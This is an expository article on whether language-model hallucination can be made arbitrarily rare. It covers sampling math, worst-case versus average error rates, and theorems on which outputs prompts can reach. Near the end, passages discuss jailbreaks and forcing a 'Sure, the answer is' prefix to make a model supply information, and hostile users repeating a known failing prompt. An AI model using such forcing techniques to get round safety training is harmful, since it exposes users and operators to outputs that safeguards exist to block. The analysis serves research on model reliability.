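# Can hallucination in large language models be driven arbitrarily low? Prompts that reach any output, and the limits of more data

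## The two claims and the terms they use

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. A user supplies a prompt, such as a question, an instruction or a whole document, and the program produces a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text to predict each token from the tokens before it. This produces a base model, which further training turns into an assistant. Either model may produce a hallucination, a plausible false statement presented as fact.

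In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model with about 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of their paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to give a day and month only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). Three attempts produced "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all wrong because his birthday is in autumn. Chatbots were still making such errors in November 2025, when the same team asked ChatGPT (running GPT-5), Claude and DeepSeek what the abbreviation PGGB stands for and received three different wrong expansions (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026).

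Two claims about such errors are easy to confuse. The elicitation claim is that for any sentence a language model can generate, some prompt elicits it. Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) hypothesize a version of this in *Taming AI Bots*, which treats a language model as a system that a user steers. If it holds, then for each false date that a model can generate, some prompt makes the model produce it. The rate claim concerns how often models hallucinate, and people assert it in opposite directions. Some hold that developers can push the rate as close to zero as they like, others that it cannot fall below some minimum. One might infer from the elicitation claim that hallucination can hardly vanish, since some prompt would elicit every falsehood a model can generate. Whether this inference works depends on what each claim measures, which depends on how a model turns numbers into sentences.

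### From token scores to sentences

The model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of some tens of thousands of tokens. Given the text so far, call it $x$, it computes a score $s_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P(v \mid x) = \frac{\exp(s_v/T)}{\sum_{u} \exp(s_u/T)}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is a positive number called the temperature. The program draws one token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until it draws a token that marks the end of the text.

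Temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If a vocabulary has two tokens with scores 2 and 0, the higher-scoring token has probability 0.88 at $T = 1$. Halving the temperature raises this to 0.98, and doubling it lowers it to 0.73. As $T$ approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, and the procedure becomes greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token. Under greedy decoding, each prompt has exactly one output, barring ties. Under sampling, the same prompt can yield different outputs, so one birthday question can produce three different dates.

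A whole response $r$ made of tokens $r_1, \dots, r_n$ has a probability too. It is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed after the prompt $c$ and the tokens already produced:

$$P(r \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(r_i \mid c, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "03" a probability of 0.10 after the birthday question. It then gives the hyphen 0.98 and "07" 0.12, and ends the response with probability 1. The response "03-07" has probability 0.10 × 0.98 × 0.12, or about 0.012.

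Softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a positive probability at every step, because $\exp(s_v/T)$ is positive however low the token's score $s_v$ is. The probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities at each step, so every finite string up to the system's length limit has positive probability after every prompt. This holds in exact arithmetic, but a computer may round an extremely small number to zero.

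This argument holds for any prompt. The string "03-07" has positive probability after the birthday question and also after a request for a pancake recipe. If "elicits" only means "gives some positive probability to", the elicitation claim is true for every prompt and every model that samples from the full softmax.

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that a model that gives every string positive probability must hallucinate with positive probability, but that hallucinations will be rare if that probability is small. It can be very small. A sentence of twenty tokens, each with a probability of one in a thousand, has probability $10^{-60}$. Soatto and colleagues use a vocabulary of the order of $10^4$ tokens and a text window of the order of $10^3$, which gives about $10^{4000}$ sequences that fill the window. Almost all of them are gibberish,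 and a well-trained model puts nearly all its probability on a tiny fraction of the rest.

A false birthday is short and fluent, so a model can give it a much higher probability than the gibberish. If a model has no information about Kalai's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, each date gets 1/365, and the false dates together get 364/365. The positivity argument establishes that the gibberish and the false date both have nonzero probability, but not how large those probabilities are.

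### Sampling rules that discard tokens

Many systems do not sample from the full softmax in any case. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) describes truncated sampling as perhaps the most popular family of methods: at each step the program keeps a core set of tokens, which depends on the text so far, and discards the others. Writing $K(x)$ for the set that survives after text $x$, the new probabilities are

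$$q(v \mid x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{P(v \mid x)}{\sum_{u \in K(x)} P(u \mid x)} & \text{if } v \in K(x), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ highest-scoring tokens. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) derives it as a softmax over those $k$ tokens, with every other token assigned probability zero. Greedy decoding is the case $k = 1$. *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (2022) formally defines nucleus sampling, also called top-p, as keeping the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen threshold, so the size of the set varies.

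The argument for positive probability fails when the zero in the second line of the formula applies, since one zero factor makes the whole product zero. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives an example. After the words "My name", the early OpenAI model GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96. With a threshold of 0.95, the nucleus contains only "is", so the program can never continue with "was", although "My name was" is grammatical. With a longer prompt, such as "Before I married, my name", "was" would presumably gain enough probability to be included. So when a system truncates, whether it can produce an output may depend on the prompt, and the elicitation claim could be false.

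*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that cutting tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has nonzero true probability, meaning that it could occur at that point in the language the model is imitating. Any such threshold also removes some tokens that could occur. The guarantee is of limited use against hallucination because real text contains false sentences as well as true ones. In the birthday case, if each date is a single token and the model spreads its probability evenly, a nucleus with threshold 0.95 keeps 347 of the 365 dates, and at most one of those is right.

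### Valid responses and hallucinations

Proofs about hallucination need a more precise definition than "plausible but false", and most of them get one without defining falsehood. For each prompt $c$, Kalai and colleagues divide the plausible responses into a set $V_c$ of valid responses and a set $E_c$ of errors. In a proof, a hallucination is any output outside $V_c$. For the question about Kalai's birthday, with the day-month format fixed, $E_c$ contains 364 wrong dates, while $V_c$ contains the right date and "I don't know". Validity depends on both the prompt and the response, so "03-07" is an error when given as Kalai's birthday but valid when the prompt asks for a copy of "03-07".

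This definition differs from ordinary usage in several ways. Merriam-Webster's entry, which Kalai and Vempala quote, requires the response to be false or misleading, and most speakers would add that the model states it with confidence. Here, confidence doesn't affect which set a response belongs to. If DeepSeek-V3 had guessed the right date by luck, the response would count as valid even though the model had no basis for it. The error set can also include things that few people would call hallucinations, such as a misspelled greeting and a wrong count of the letters in a word, both examples in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The 2025 paper limits the analysis to plausible strings, which excludes gibberish, and the 2026 version adds that the main result still holds if nonsense counts as error.

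Whether $V_c$ includes abstention, which means declining to answer, makes the largest difference. A model that always answers "I don't know" never hallucinates if that answer is in $V_c$ for every prompt, but it is always wrong if that answer is never in $V_c$. Authors differ on whether to include it, so a result that allows abstention may seem to contradict one that does not, when the two are about different sets.

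Researchers also often use "hallucination" for content in a summary that the source article does not support. Kalai and Vempala call this closed-domain hallucination and distinguish it from open-domain hallucination, in which the output lacks a factual basis in the training data. By the closed-domain definition, a summary that adds a true fact from elsewhere contains a hallucination, while one that faithfully repeats the article's mistake does not. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why closed-domain errors must occur, because a system that can check summaries against the source can filter out the bad ones. This check is not available for the birthday question, which comes without a source document.

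A related distinction is between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the prompt, and extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials. That error is intrinsic because the prompt contains the word. Other papers use one term for all of these errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, for example, counts outputs that are factually incorrect, unsupported or unfaithful to the context. The set notation works with any of these definitions, because $V_c$ can contain true answers or summaries that the document supports. This flexibility is useful in mathematics, but anyone comparing results has to check what the sets contain in each case.

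### The hallucination rate and the worst-case rate

Fix a model and a prompt $c$. The probability that the response is an error is the sum of the probabilities of all the errors:

$$h(c) = \sum_{r \in E_c} P(r \mid c)$$

The model that spreads its probability evenly over the dates has an $h(c)$ of 364/365 on the birthday question. If it answered "I don't know" nine times in ten and guessed evenly otherwise, $h(c)$ would fall to about 0.1.

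To get from one prompt to a rate for the model, one has to say which prompts people send and how often. The prompt distribution $\mu$ does this by giving each prompt $c$ a probability $\mu(c)$. The hallucination rate is then the average

$$H_\mu = \sum_{c} \mu(c)\, h(c)$$

which is the error rate that Kalai and colleagues use, written in two steps. The worst-case rate drops the weights and takes the single prompt on which the model does worst:

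$$H_{\max} = \max_{c}\, h(c)$$

(With infinitely many prompts there may be no single worst one, and the least upper bound takes the place of the maximum.)

Published figures for a model's "hallucination rate" often omit the subscript on $H_\mu$. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination in computer code, gives an idea of how much the subscript matters. It put the same prompts to 17 models and found that the identity of the prompt explained 34% of the variance in the outcome, while the identity of the model explained 15%. Nearly every model hallucinated when a request involved plausible-sounding software packages that do not exist. The same model will therefore have a higher hallucination rate on a test with many such requests than on a test with few. The exact percentages are for that benchmark and may differ for questions about birthdays.

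Kalai and Vempala illustrate this dependence with two extreme cases. In the first, a prompt has no factual completion, such as a request to continue "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". If $\mu$ puts all its weight on the worst such prompt, the hallucination rate equals the worst-case rate, which is terrible. In the second, the prompts are complete documents that contain all the facts, so a correct continuation is empty and the model has no facts left to get wrong. Changing $\mu$ alone can move the same model from one case to the other.

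The elicitation claim is that for every response $r$ the model can generate, there is a prompt $c$ for which $P(r \mid c)$ is large enough. Depending on the version of the claim, "large enough" can mean any positive probability, enough to make $r$ the greedy output, or near certainty. The claim does not involve the distribution $\mu$. If $r$ is also an error for $c$, then $h(c)$ is at least $P(r \mid c)$, and so is the worst-case rate. The optimistic version of the rate claim is that for every $\varepsilon > 0$, developers can obtain a model with $H_\mu < \varepsilon$. $H_\mu$ weights each prompt by $\mu(c)$, so a prompt that nobody sends does not affect it.

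An average cannot exceed its largest term, so $H_\mu \le H_{\max}$ for every prompt distribution. Making the worst-case rate small would therefore make the average rate small for every distribution, but a small average rate does not guarantee a small worst-case rate. Which rate deserves attention depends largely on who writes the prompts. For people asking ordinary questions, it is the average over those questions. An operator who expects hostile users has reason to look at the worst case, because such users choose $c$ themselves.

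## Arguments that some prompt reaches any given output

The claim that some prompt can elicit any given output has three readings, depending on how probable the prompt must make the output. The positive-probability reading requires only a probability above zero, which is trivially true when sampling from the full softmax because every token has a positive probability. The greedy reading requires greedy decoding from the prompt to produce exactly that output. The near-certainty reading requires a model that samples its tokens to produce the output almost every time.

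A response that meets the near-certainty reading also meets the greedy one. Its probability is a product of factors that are at most 1, so if the product is above one half, every factor is too, and each token is the most likely at its step. The converse is false. If each of a response's twenty tokens is the most likely at its step but has probability 0.3, greedy decoding always produces the response, while sampling at $T = 1$ produces it with probability $0.3^{20}$, or about 3 in 100 billion. Lowering the temperature towards zero raises that probability towards 1.

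The phrase "any sentence a language model can generate" is also ambiguous. If it means any sentence that greedy decoding produces from some prompt, the greedy reading is true by definition. The claim has content only if one defines the set of sentences another way, such as all strings up to a certain length or everything a person might write.

### Controllability of meaningful sentences

Soatto and colleagues use control theory, the branch of engineering mathematics that studies which states an operator can steer a system into. They limit the outputs they consider to roughly what a person might write. They write $\mathcal{I}$ for the sentence segments found on the internet and $\sigma(\mathcal{I})$ for everything that can be made by joining, completing and cutting those segments. They call a set of complete sentences meaningful if it lies inside $\sigma(\mathcal{I})$. The definition excludes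 random strings of tokens but includes falsehoods, because a meaningful sentence need not be accurate or logically consistent. For example, a sentence that gives Kalai's birthday as 3 July is meaningful.

The reachable set $\mathcal{R}$ contains the complete sentences that the model can generate from some starting token. The authors then add a probability threshold $\theta$:

$$\mathcal{R}_\theta = \{ s \in \mathcal{R} : P(s) \ge \theta \}$$

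A model is well-trained if $\mathcal{R}_\theta \subseteq \sigma(\mathcal{I})$ for some positive $\theta$. It is controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting token leads the model to generate that sentence with probability close to 1 in a limited number of steps. Controllability is thus a form of the near-certainty reading.

Being well-trained in this sense does little to make a model controllable. The definition limits which sentences a model can generate often but doesn't require it to generate every meaningful sentence, so a model that answers "Hello." to everything would qualify. The threshold also limits how many sentences a user can obtain. After any starting text, the probabilities of all complete sentences add up to at most 1, so at most $1/\theta$ of them can have probability $\theta$ or more, and only one can have a probability above one half. A user who chooses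 a single starting token from a vocabulary of 10,000 can therefore obtain at most 10,000 sentences with near certainty, far fewer than people might write. Soatto and colleagues go on to give the user more control, first over part of a sentence and then over alternate turns in a conversation.

With this wider control, the claim that every sentence has a prompt rests on an assumption. Soatto and colleagues hypothesize that, for each generated sentence, at least one input leads the model to generate it. They build this into their Postulate 1 by assuming that the function $F_w$, which maps the contents of the model's text window at one moment to its contents at the next, is surjective. This means that $F_w$ reaches every element of its output space, both for arbitrary sentences and for meaningful ones. They do not prove the postulate, which they call "the most fragile element of our analysis",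 and they add that an adequate test would need larger experiments than were feasible in 2023.

For arbitrary sentences and greedy decoding, one can assess the postulate without an experiment. A generation step drops the oldest of the $C$ tokens in the window and appends the new token $f(x)$:

$$(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_C) \mapsto (x_2, \dots, x_C, f(x))$$

The window before a chosen window $(y_1, \dots, y_C)$ must have the form $(x_1, y_1, \dots, y_{C-1})$, where only $x_1$ is free. $F_w$ is therefore surjective only if changing this one token, perhaps thousands of tokens back, can make the next token any token in the vocabulary, whatever the text in between. No real model is likely to behave like this.

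The postulate also describes $F_w$ as not injective, which means that two different windows can lead to the same one. The set of possible windows is finite, and a function from a finite set to itself that sends two elements to the same place must miss some element. A deterministic $F_w$ therefore cannot be surjective without also being injective. If $F_w$ is meant to include sampling, one window can lead to several and the conflict disappears, but "surjective" then means only that each window has positive probability.

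Soatto and colleagues prove two theorems that give conditions for controllability. In their model of a conversation, the chatbot and the user take turns adding one token each. The last $\ell$ tokens of the window are controllable if, from any starting window, the user can make the window end in any chosen sequence of $\ell$ tokens by adding a finite number of tokens. Because the two take turns, the user supplies about half of those $\ell$ tokens.

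Theorem 1 gives a necessary condition for controllability. Suppose $\ell = 4$ and the target ends in $a, b, c, d$. The user types $d$, so the hard part is getting the model to write $c$ when the window ends in $a, b$. The text before $a, b$ can be chosen freely. Controllability therefore requires that, for all tokens $a$, $b$ and $c$, some earlier text makes the model write $c$ after $a, b$. For general $\ell$, the function from the first $C - \ell + 2$ tokens to the next token must be surjective, whatever the last $\ell - 2$ tokens are. A model that follows instructions given early in the window might come close to meeting this condition.

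The sufficient condition in Theorem 2 is much stronger. It concerns the token at position $C - \ell + 2$ if $\ell$ is even and $C - \ell + 1$ if it is odd. Suppose that, whenever the rest of the window is fixed, the function from this token to the model's next token is a bijection, so that each choice gives a different next token and every token in the vocabulary occurs. Then the last $\ell$ tokens are controllable, because the user can solve for the token that will later make the model write whatever the target requires. Two windows that differ only at this position and have the same next token are enough to violate the condition. Changing "Hello" to "Hi" at the top of a long letter will usually leave the next word of the letter unchanged, so real models almost certainly fail the condition. Models that meet the necessary condition but fail the sufficient one may or may not be controllable.

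Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, object that these results are hard to use because they cover only meaningful sentences, which leaves out unusual inputs and outputs. Users can type gibberish, and Soatto and colleagues concede that one cannot predict the reachable set of a model that receives it.

### The counting objection

Under greedy decoding, each prompt produces one output, so a model can reach at most as many outputs as there are allowed prompts. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, $a$ and $b$, and prompts may contain at most two tokens. There are seven such prompts (the empty one, $a$, $b$, $aa$, $ab$, $ba$ and $bb$) but eight possible outputs of three tokens. At least one of those outputs is therefore unreachable, whatever the model's parameters are.

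With a vocabulary of $v$ tokens and prompts of at most $k$ tokens, the number of prompts is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} v^i = \frac{v^{k+1}-1}{v-1} < v^{k+1}$$

and $v^{k+1}$ is the number of outputs with $k+1$ tokens. For $v = 2$ the prompts fall short by one. For $v = 10{,}000$ they can reach fewer than one in 9,999 of these outputs, and each further output token divides that share by another 10,000.

The objection to the near-certainty reading still applies when the model samples its responses, because each prompt has at most one response with a probability above one half. The objection is weaker if a probability of one in a million is enough, since each prompt can then have up to a million such responses. It does not apply to the positive-probability reading.

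The objection also holds only if prompt length is limited. Without a limit there are infinitely many prompts, and counting alone cannot rule out that they reach every finite output. Real systems have a limit. If prompt and response share a window of 1,000 tokens, a response of 501 tokens leaves room for a prompt of at most 499. There are fewer such prompts than 501-token responses, so some of those responses are unreachable. For short responses such as "03-07", there are far more prompts than responses, so counting does not rule out reaching all of them. A model that reliably followed the instruction "Repeat the following text" would reach every output short enough for the window to hold the instruction and two copies of the output. This is consistent with the counting argument because each prompt would be longer than its output.

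There are too few prompts of limited length to reach every string, but the strings they miss may all be gibberish, as almost all long strings are. For every sentence that a person would recognize as a sentence, there may still be a prompt that produces it.

### Layers that reach every vector

Another line of argument concerns the model's internal computation. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector of $d$ numbers. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors, and the last resulting vector determines the scores for the next token. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, ask which kinds of layer are surjective as functions from vectors to vectors.

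Whether a layer can reach every output can depend on its parameters. A layer whose weights are all zero gives the same output for every input, but training is very unlikely to produce such a layer. Jiang and Haghtalab therefore call a class of networks almost always surjective if, for all parameter values outside a set of measure zero, the network reaches every output except possibly a set of measure zero. A set has measure zero if it has no volume, as a line has no area in a plane. Since training involves random choices, they consider it exceedingly unlikely that a trained model's parameters fall in the excluded set.

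Their main positive result concerns pre-layer normalization with a residual connection, a common design in modern transformers. A layer of this kind computes

$$g(x) = x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

Here $f$ can be any continuous function, such as an attention layer, which mixes information from different positions in the text. Layer normalization (LN) centres the vector, rescales it to a fixed length and applies a learned scaling and shift. The lone $x$ is the residual connection, a copy of the input that bypasses $f$.

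The case where $x$ is a single number instead of a vector shows why $g$ is surjective. Suppose the term added to $x$ varies continuously and always lies between −3 and 3, and the desired output is 10. The output is at most 10 at $x = 7$ and at least 10 at $x = 13$, so it equals 10 at some $x$ from 7 to 13. The same argument works for any target, because $x$ can be made large enough in either direction to outweigh the bounded term.

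With vectors, the proof goes as follows. The output of LN has bounded length, and a continuous function is bounded on a bounded, closed region, so there is a number $M$ such that $f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$ is never longer than $M$. For a target $y$, define

$$F(x) = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

The length of $F(x)$ is at most $\|y\| + M$, so $F$ maps the ball of radius $\|y\| + M + 1$ into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous function from a ball into itself maps at least one point to itself. Such a point $x^*$ satisfies $x^* = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x^*))$, and rearranging gives $g(x^*) = y$.

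The only property of $f$ that this proof uses is continuity, so the result holds for a randomly initialized model as well as for one that has had months of safety training. The proof also extends to sequences of vectors and to other normalizations with bounded output. A composition of surjective functions is surjective, so a stack of such layers is too.

Without the residual connection, surjectivity can fail. Jiang and Haghtalab show this for two-layer networks with ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each output coordinate of such a network is a weighted sum of non-negative numbers plus a constant. If all the weights for a coordinate are positive, that coordinate can never fall below its constant. Such parameters fill a region with positive volume, so they are not isolated exceptions. The same argument works for GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, because it also has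 a finite minimum.

Plain softmax attention also fails to be surjective for a region of parameters with positive volume. Its output at each position is a weighted average of vectors computed from that position and earlier ones. For parameters in this region, the weight that the second position gives to itself shrinks extremely fast as its input vector grows, so lengthening that vector further has little effect on the output. If the first output vector is short, the second therefore can't exceed a certain length, and pairs with a longer second vector are unreachable. Retention, a variant of attention without the softmax, is almost always surjective.

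### From free vectors to typed prompts

These theorems assume that someone can feed any vector into the model. A person who types a prompt can only use vectors from the finite list of token embeddings. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that their theorems do not directly apply to prompt-based attacks that exploit token-by-token generation.

If prompt length is limited, the map from prompts to output vectors cannot be surjective, because finitely many prompts give finitely many vectors, which cannot cover a continuous space. However, to make a token the greedy choice, a prompt only needs to produce some vector in the region where that token has the highest score.

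Freely chosen input vectors can often make a given token nearly certain. If $b$ is the final vector and $h_i$ is the output embedding of token $i$, the token's score is the inner product $b \cdot h_i$. Surjectivity guarantees an input for which $b = \lambda h_i$. If $h_i \cdot h_i$ is larger than $h_i \cdot h_j$ for every other token $j$, the probability of token $i$ approaches 1 as $\lambda$ grows, which would satisfy the near-certainty reading for one token. Without this condition on the embeddings, the method can fail. For example, if embeddings had a single coordinate and three tokens had the values −1, 0.2 and 1, the token at 0.2 could never have the highest score, because the token at 1 would win for every positive $b$ and the token at −1 for every negative $b$.

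Typed prompts also prevent $\lambda$ from growing without limit. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that a stack of the layers described above moves the vector at each position by at most a constant $B$, which depends on the parameters but not on the input. A typed token starts from one of finitely many embeddings, so every final vector lies within a bounded region. The probability that a typed prompt can give to any token therefore has a ceiling below 1. This ceiling may be extremely close to 1, since $B$ can be large, but typed prompts cannot make a token arbitrarily likely, as the argument requires.

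The constant $B$ also limits what the model can generate in several steps. Suppose the model's first output vector, $b_1$, goes straight back in as the next input, and the model then produces $b_2$. The distance between $b_1$ and $b_2$ is at most $B$, so no input gives a pair with $b_1 = 0$ and $b_2$ longer than $B$. A transformer that reaches every vector in one step therefore cannot reach every pair of vectors in two, whatever its parameters. A chatbot picks a token from $b_1$ and feeds in that token's embedding instead, so this result does not quite describe a chatbot either. Jiang and Haghtalab call the limitation "arguably reassuring", because surjectivity in that setting could point to a wider vulnerability.

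Surjectivity holds again if the user can supply a new vector before each output. The paper proves this for a robot controller, a transformer that receives a new observation before it chooses each action. For almost any sequence of actions, some sequence of observations produces it. The chatbot of Soatto and colleagues has a similar structure, except that the user adds a token, rather than a vector, after each of the model's tokens.

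Jiang and Haghtalab tested their theory on GPT-2 with 45 target texts of up to 50 words. Twenty were sentences from 2025 New York Times articles, which the 2019 model cannot have seen in training, and 25 were strings of random words. For each output token in turn, the program adjusted one free input vector by gradient descent, which changes numbers step by step to reduce an error. It found suitable inputs for all 45 texts, at about ten seconds per token. This is good evidence for the theorem about vectors but little evidence about prompts, because the program chose a separate vector for every target token, and users cannot enter those vectors as text.

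Jiang and Haghtalab stress that surjectivity guarantees only that an input exists for each output, and that finding it may be intractable in the worst case. They add that this offers no protection if attackers succeed on easier cases, as the many known jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) suggest they often do. A user who wants a particular output usually has to know it already, and so learns nothing from getting it, as when someone asks a model to repeat a text. A partial target can be more useful. An attacker who forces the model to begin with "Sure, the answer is" makes the model more likely to go on to supply information the attacker did not have.

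### Injective models

Surjectivity is easily confused with injectivity, the property that Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) establish in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. A function is injective if different inputs always have different outputs. If ten passengers board a plane with 100 seats and no two share a seat, the assignment of seats to passengers is injective, but it is not surjective because 90 seats stay empty.

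Nikolaou and colleagues study the function that maps a typed prompt to the model's internal vector at the last token, which the model uses to compute the next token's scores. They prove that, with probability one over the random initial parameters, no two different prompts within the context window have the same vector, and that this remains true after any finite number of ordinary training steps. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their vectors is a real-analytic function of the parameters, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near each point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. The proof gives an example of parameters for which the two vectors differ, so the distance is not zero everywhere. Random initialization therefore avoids the parameters that make the vectors equal, with probability one, and they show that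 gradient descent does not move the model into that set. In billions of comparisons across six models, they found no two prompts with the same vector.

The word "invertible" in the title applies to vectors that come from a prompt. Given the internal vectors at every position of a layer, the paper's algorithm recovers the exact prompt that produced them. It does not find a prompt that would produce an arbitrary vector or an arbitrary output sentence. Only finitely many prompts fit within the window, so almost every vector in the space has no prompt that produces it.

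Injectivity is also lost once the program selects a token. In the example with a two-token vocabulary, there are seven prompts but only two possible next tokens, so some prompts must lead to the same greedy choice. The result by Nikolaou and colleagues is about internal vectors, so it does not contradict the statement by Soatto and colleagues that the map between sentences is not injective.

### Limits when part of the text is fixed

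A user often controls only part of what the model reads. Bhargava and colleagues study greedy decoding when some text, called the imposed state, is already in place and the user can add a prompt before it. With the imposed text "Adam Kalai's birthday is", a date is reachable if some prompt before these words makes that date the greedy continuation. The definition excludes the trivial case where the user writes the date in the model's place.

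For a single self-attention layer, they prove a condition under which a target is out of reach. Consider one position in the imposed text. Let $o$ be the layer's output vector there when the user adds nothing, and let $o_\perp$ be the part of $o$ that is perpendicular to the target vector. The target is unreachable with $k$ prompt tokens if, at any imposed position,

$$\|o_\perp\| > k\gamma, \qquad \gamma = \frac{e^{\alpha}\,\sigma_v M_u}{g}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sigma_q \sigma_{\mathrm{key}} M_u M_x}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{key}}}}$$

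$M_u$ is the length of the longest vector in the prompt, and $M_x$ is the length of the longest vector in the imposed text. An attention layer multiplies each vector separately by a query, a key and a value matrix, and $\sigma_q$, $\sigma_{\mathrm{key}}$ and $\sigma_v$ are the largest factors by which these matrices can stretch a vector. Multiplying by the key matrix gives a key vector, which has $d_{\mathrm{key}}$ entries. The total weight that the position gives to the imposed text before the layer normalizes the weights is $g$.

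The inequality comes from a limit on how much the prompt can change the layer's output, which is a weighted average of contributions from the imposed text and the prompt. The output hits the target exactly only if the parts of these contributions perpendicular to the target cancel. Before normalization, the imposed text contributes a perpendicular part of length $g\|o_\perp\|$. Each prompt token has a weight of at most $e^\alpha$ and a value vector no longer than $\sigma_v M_u$, so $k$ tokens together contribute at most $k e^\alpha \sigma_v M_u$. If this is less than $g\|o_\perp\|$, the prompt cannot cancel the imposed text's perpendicular part. For example, with the invented values $\|o_\perp\| = 3$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, five prompt tokens are too few, but with six the theorem no longer rules out the target.

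The bound grows in proportion to $k$, so the theorem rules out fewer targets as prompts get longer. The bound may also be loose. At $\alpha = 10$, the factor $e^\alpha$ is about 22,000, and the theorem then rules out very little unless $g$ is of a similar size. A target that meets the bound may still be unreachable. The theorem covers one attention layer, without the residual connections and feed-forward networks of a full transformer block, and Bhargava and colleagues leave the extension to full blocks as an open problem.

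This is compatible with the surjectivity of whole transformers. Jiang and Haghtalab let every input vector vary, including the one at the position where they read the output, and the residual connection carries that vector through the layers. In the setting of Bhargava and colleagues, the vector at that position is part of the imposed text, so the user cannot change it. The bound that Jiang and Haghtalab prove then keeps the output within distance $B$ of a fixed vector, whatever the user chooses for the rest of the input.

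*When control meets large language models* (2026) combines the theorem with prompt searches like those of Bhargava and colleagues, which found short prompts that make a model output many chosen next tokens. The prompts a search finds give a lower bound on the reachable set, and the theorem gives an upper bound. The two bounds do not yet apply to the same set, because the searches deal with tokens from complete models, while the theorem deals with vectors from a single layer.

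### Estimating the reachable set by sampling

More recent work replaces proofs about architecture with statistical estimates. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) treat the model as a black box and estimate which values of a measured attribute, such as response length or formality, a user can bring about in a dialogue. They say earlier theory, including that of Soatto and colleagues, often rests on impractical assumptions. Their method assumes only that the attribute has a bounded range.

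Text prompts limit what this approach can ask for. There are at most countably many prompts, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, while a formality score between 0 and 1 could in principle take uncountably many values. Most exact scores are therefore unreachable for a trivial reason. Cheng and colleagues deal with this by accepting a margin of error. They divide the range of scores into $N$ bins, draw $m$ prompts at random, and record which bins the responses fall into. If

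$$m \ge \max\left(N, \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the sample has hit every bin that a random prompt reaches with probability $p$ or more. For ten bins and values of 0.05 for both $p$ and $\delta$, 104 samples are enough.

A system is controllable on a set of output values if every starting prompt can lead to each of them. Cheng and colleagues found that current language and image models are seldom controllable, even on simple tasks, and that controllability depends heavily on the model and the task. This is evidence against the assumption that users can steer any model to any result by ordinary prompting.

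It is weaker evidence about whether a suitable prompt exists at all. The guarantee covers outcomes that random prompts reach with probability at least $p$, so a sample can easily miss an output that only one prompt in a billion produces. The method would also be infeasible for individual sentences, because the sample must contain at least as many prompts as there are bins, and a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows $10^{40}$ outputs of ten tokens.

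## What a reachable falsehood implies for the hallucination rate

Even if some prompt elicits a particular falsehood, developers may still be able to make hallucination rare. People may almost never send that prompt, and the falsehood may be a valid response to it.

### One bad prompt and the average

Take a model that always answers one prompt, $c^*$, with a falsehood. One in every ten million prompts that people send is $c^*$, and on all others the model errs 0.1% of the time. The hallucination rate is

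$$H_\mu = 10^{-7} \times 1 + (1 - 10^{-7}) \times 0.001 \approx 0.0010001$$

Ten million prompts produce about 10,000 hallucinations on ordinary questions and one on $c^*$. A developer who fixed the response to $c^*$ would lower the rate from 0.10001% to 0.1%. But a user who knows $c^*$ can get the falsehood every time, so the worst-case rate is 100%.

If there are many bad prompts, their total probability matters more than their number. A thousand prompts like $c^*$ would raise the average to 0.11%, and a million to about 10%. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) points out that even an infinite set of bad prompts can have an arbitrarily small total probability. A low average also limits how often people send bad prompts. If $H_\mu$ is 0.1%, the prompts on which the model errs at least half the time have a total probability of at most 0.2%, since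 each adds at least half its probability to the average.

As long as people send $c^*$, this model's rate cannot fall below $10^{-7}$. But under the optimistic claim, developers can change the model, and a better one may fail only on a rarer prompt. Refuting the claim therefore requires a lower bound that holds for all models. Knowing only that every model fails on some prompt gives a very weak bound. Of the $10^{4000}$ possible windows that Soatto and colleagues consider, the least likely has a probability of at most $10^{-4000}$, so the rate could be that low. Kalai and Vempala derive their much higher lower bound from rare facts in the training data, for text generated without a prompt.

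The average rate also changes when users send different prompts. If hostile users learn of $c^*$ and send it until it makes up one prompt in a thousand, the rate roughly doubles to 0.2%, although the model is the same. Kalai and Vempala describe the two extremes of this effect, one with complete documents as prompts and one with only the worst prompt.

Even after Kalai and Vempala's prompt about the 15 Elves of San Salami, a model could continue with a retraction, such as "actually never mind, I have no idea". They consider this unlikely if the training data contain no such retractions. Developers can add retractions in later training, and if these count as valid, the prompt need not cause a hallucination.

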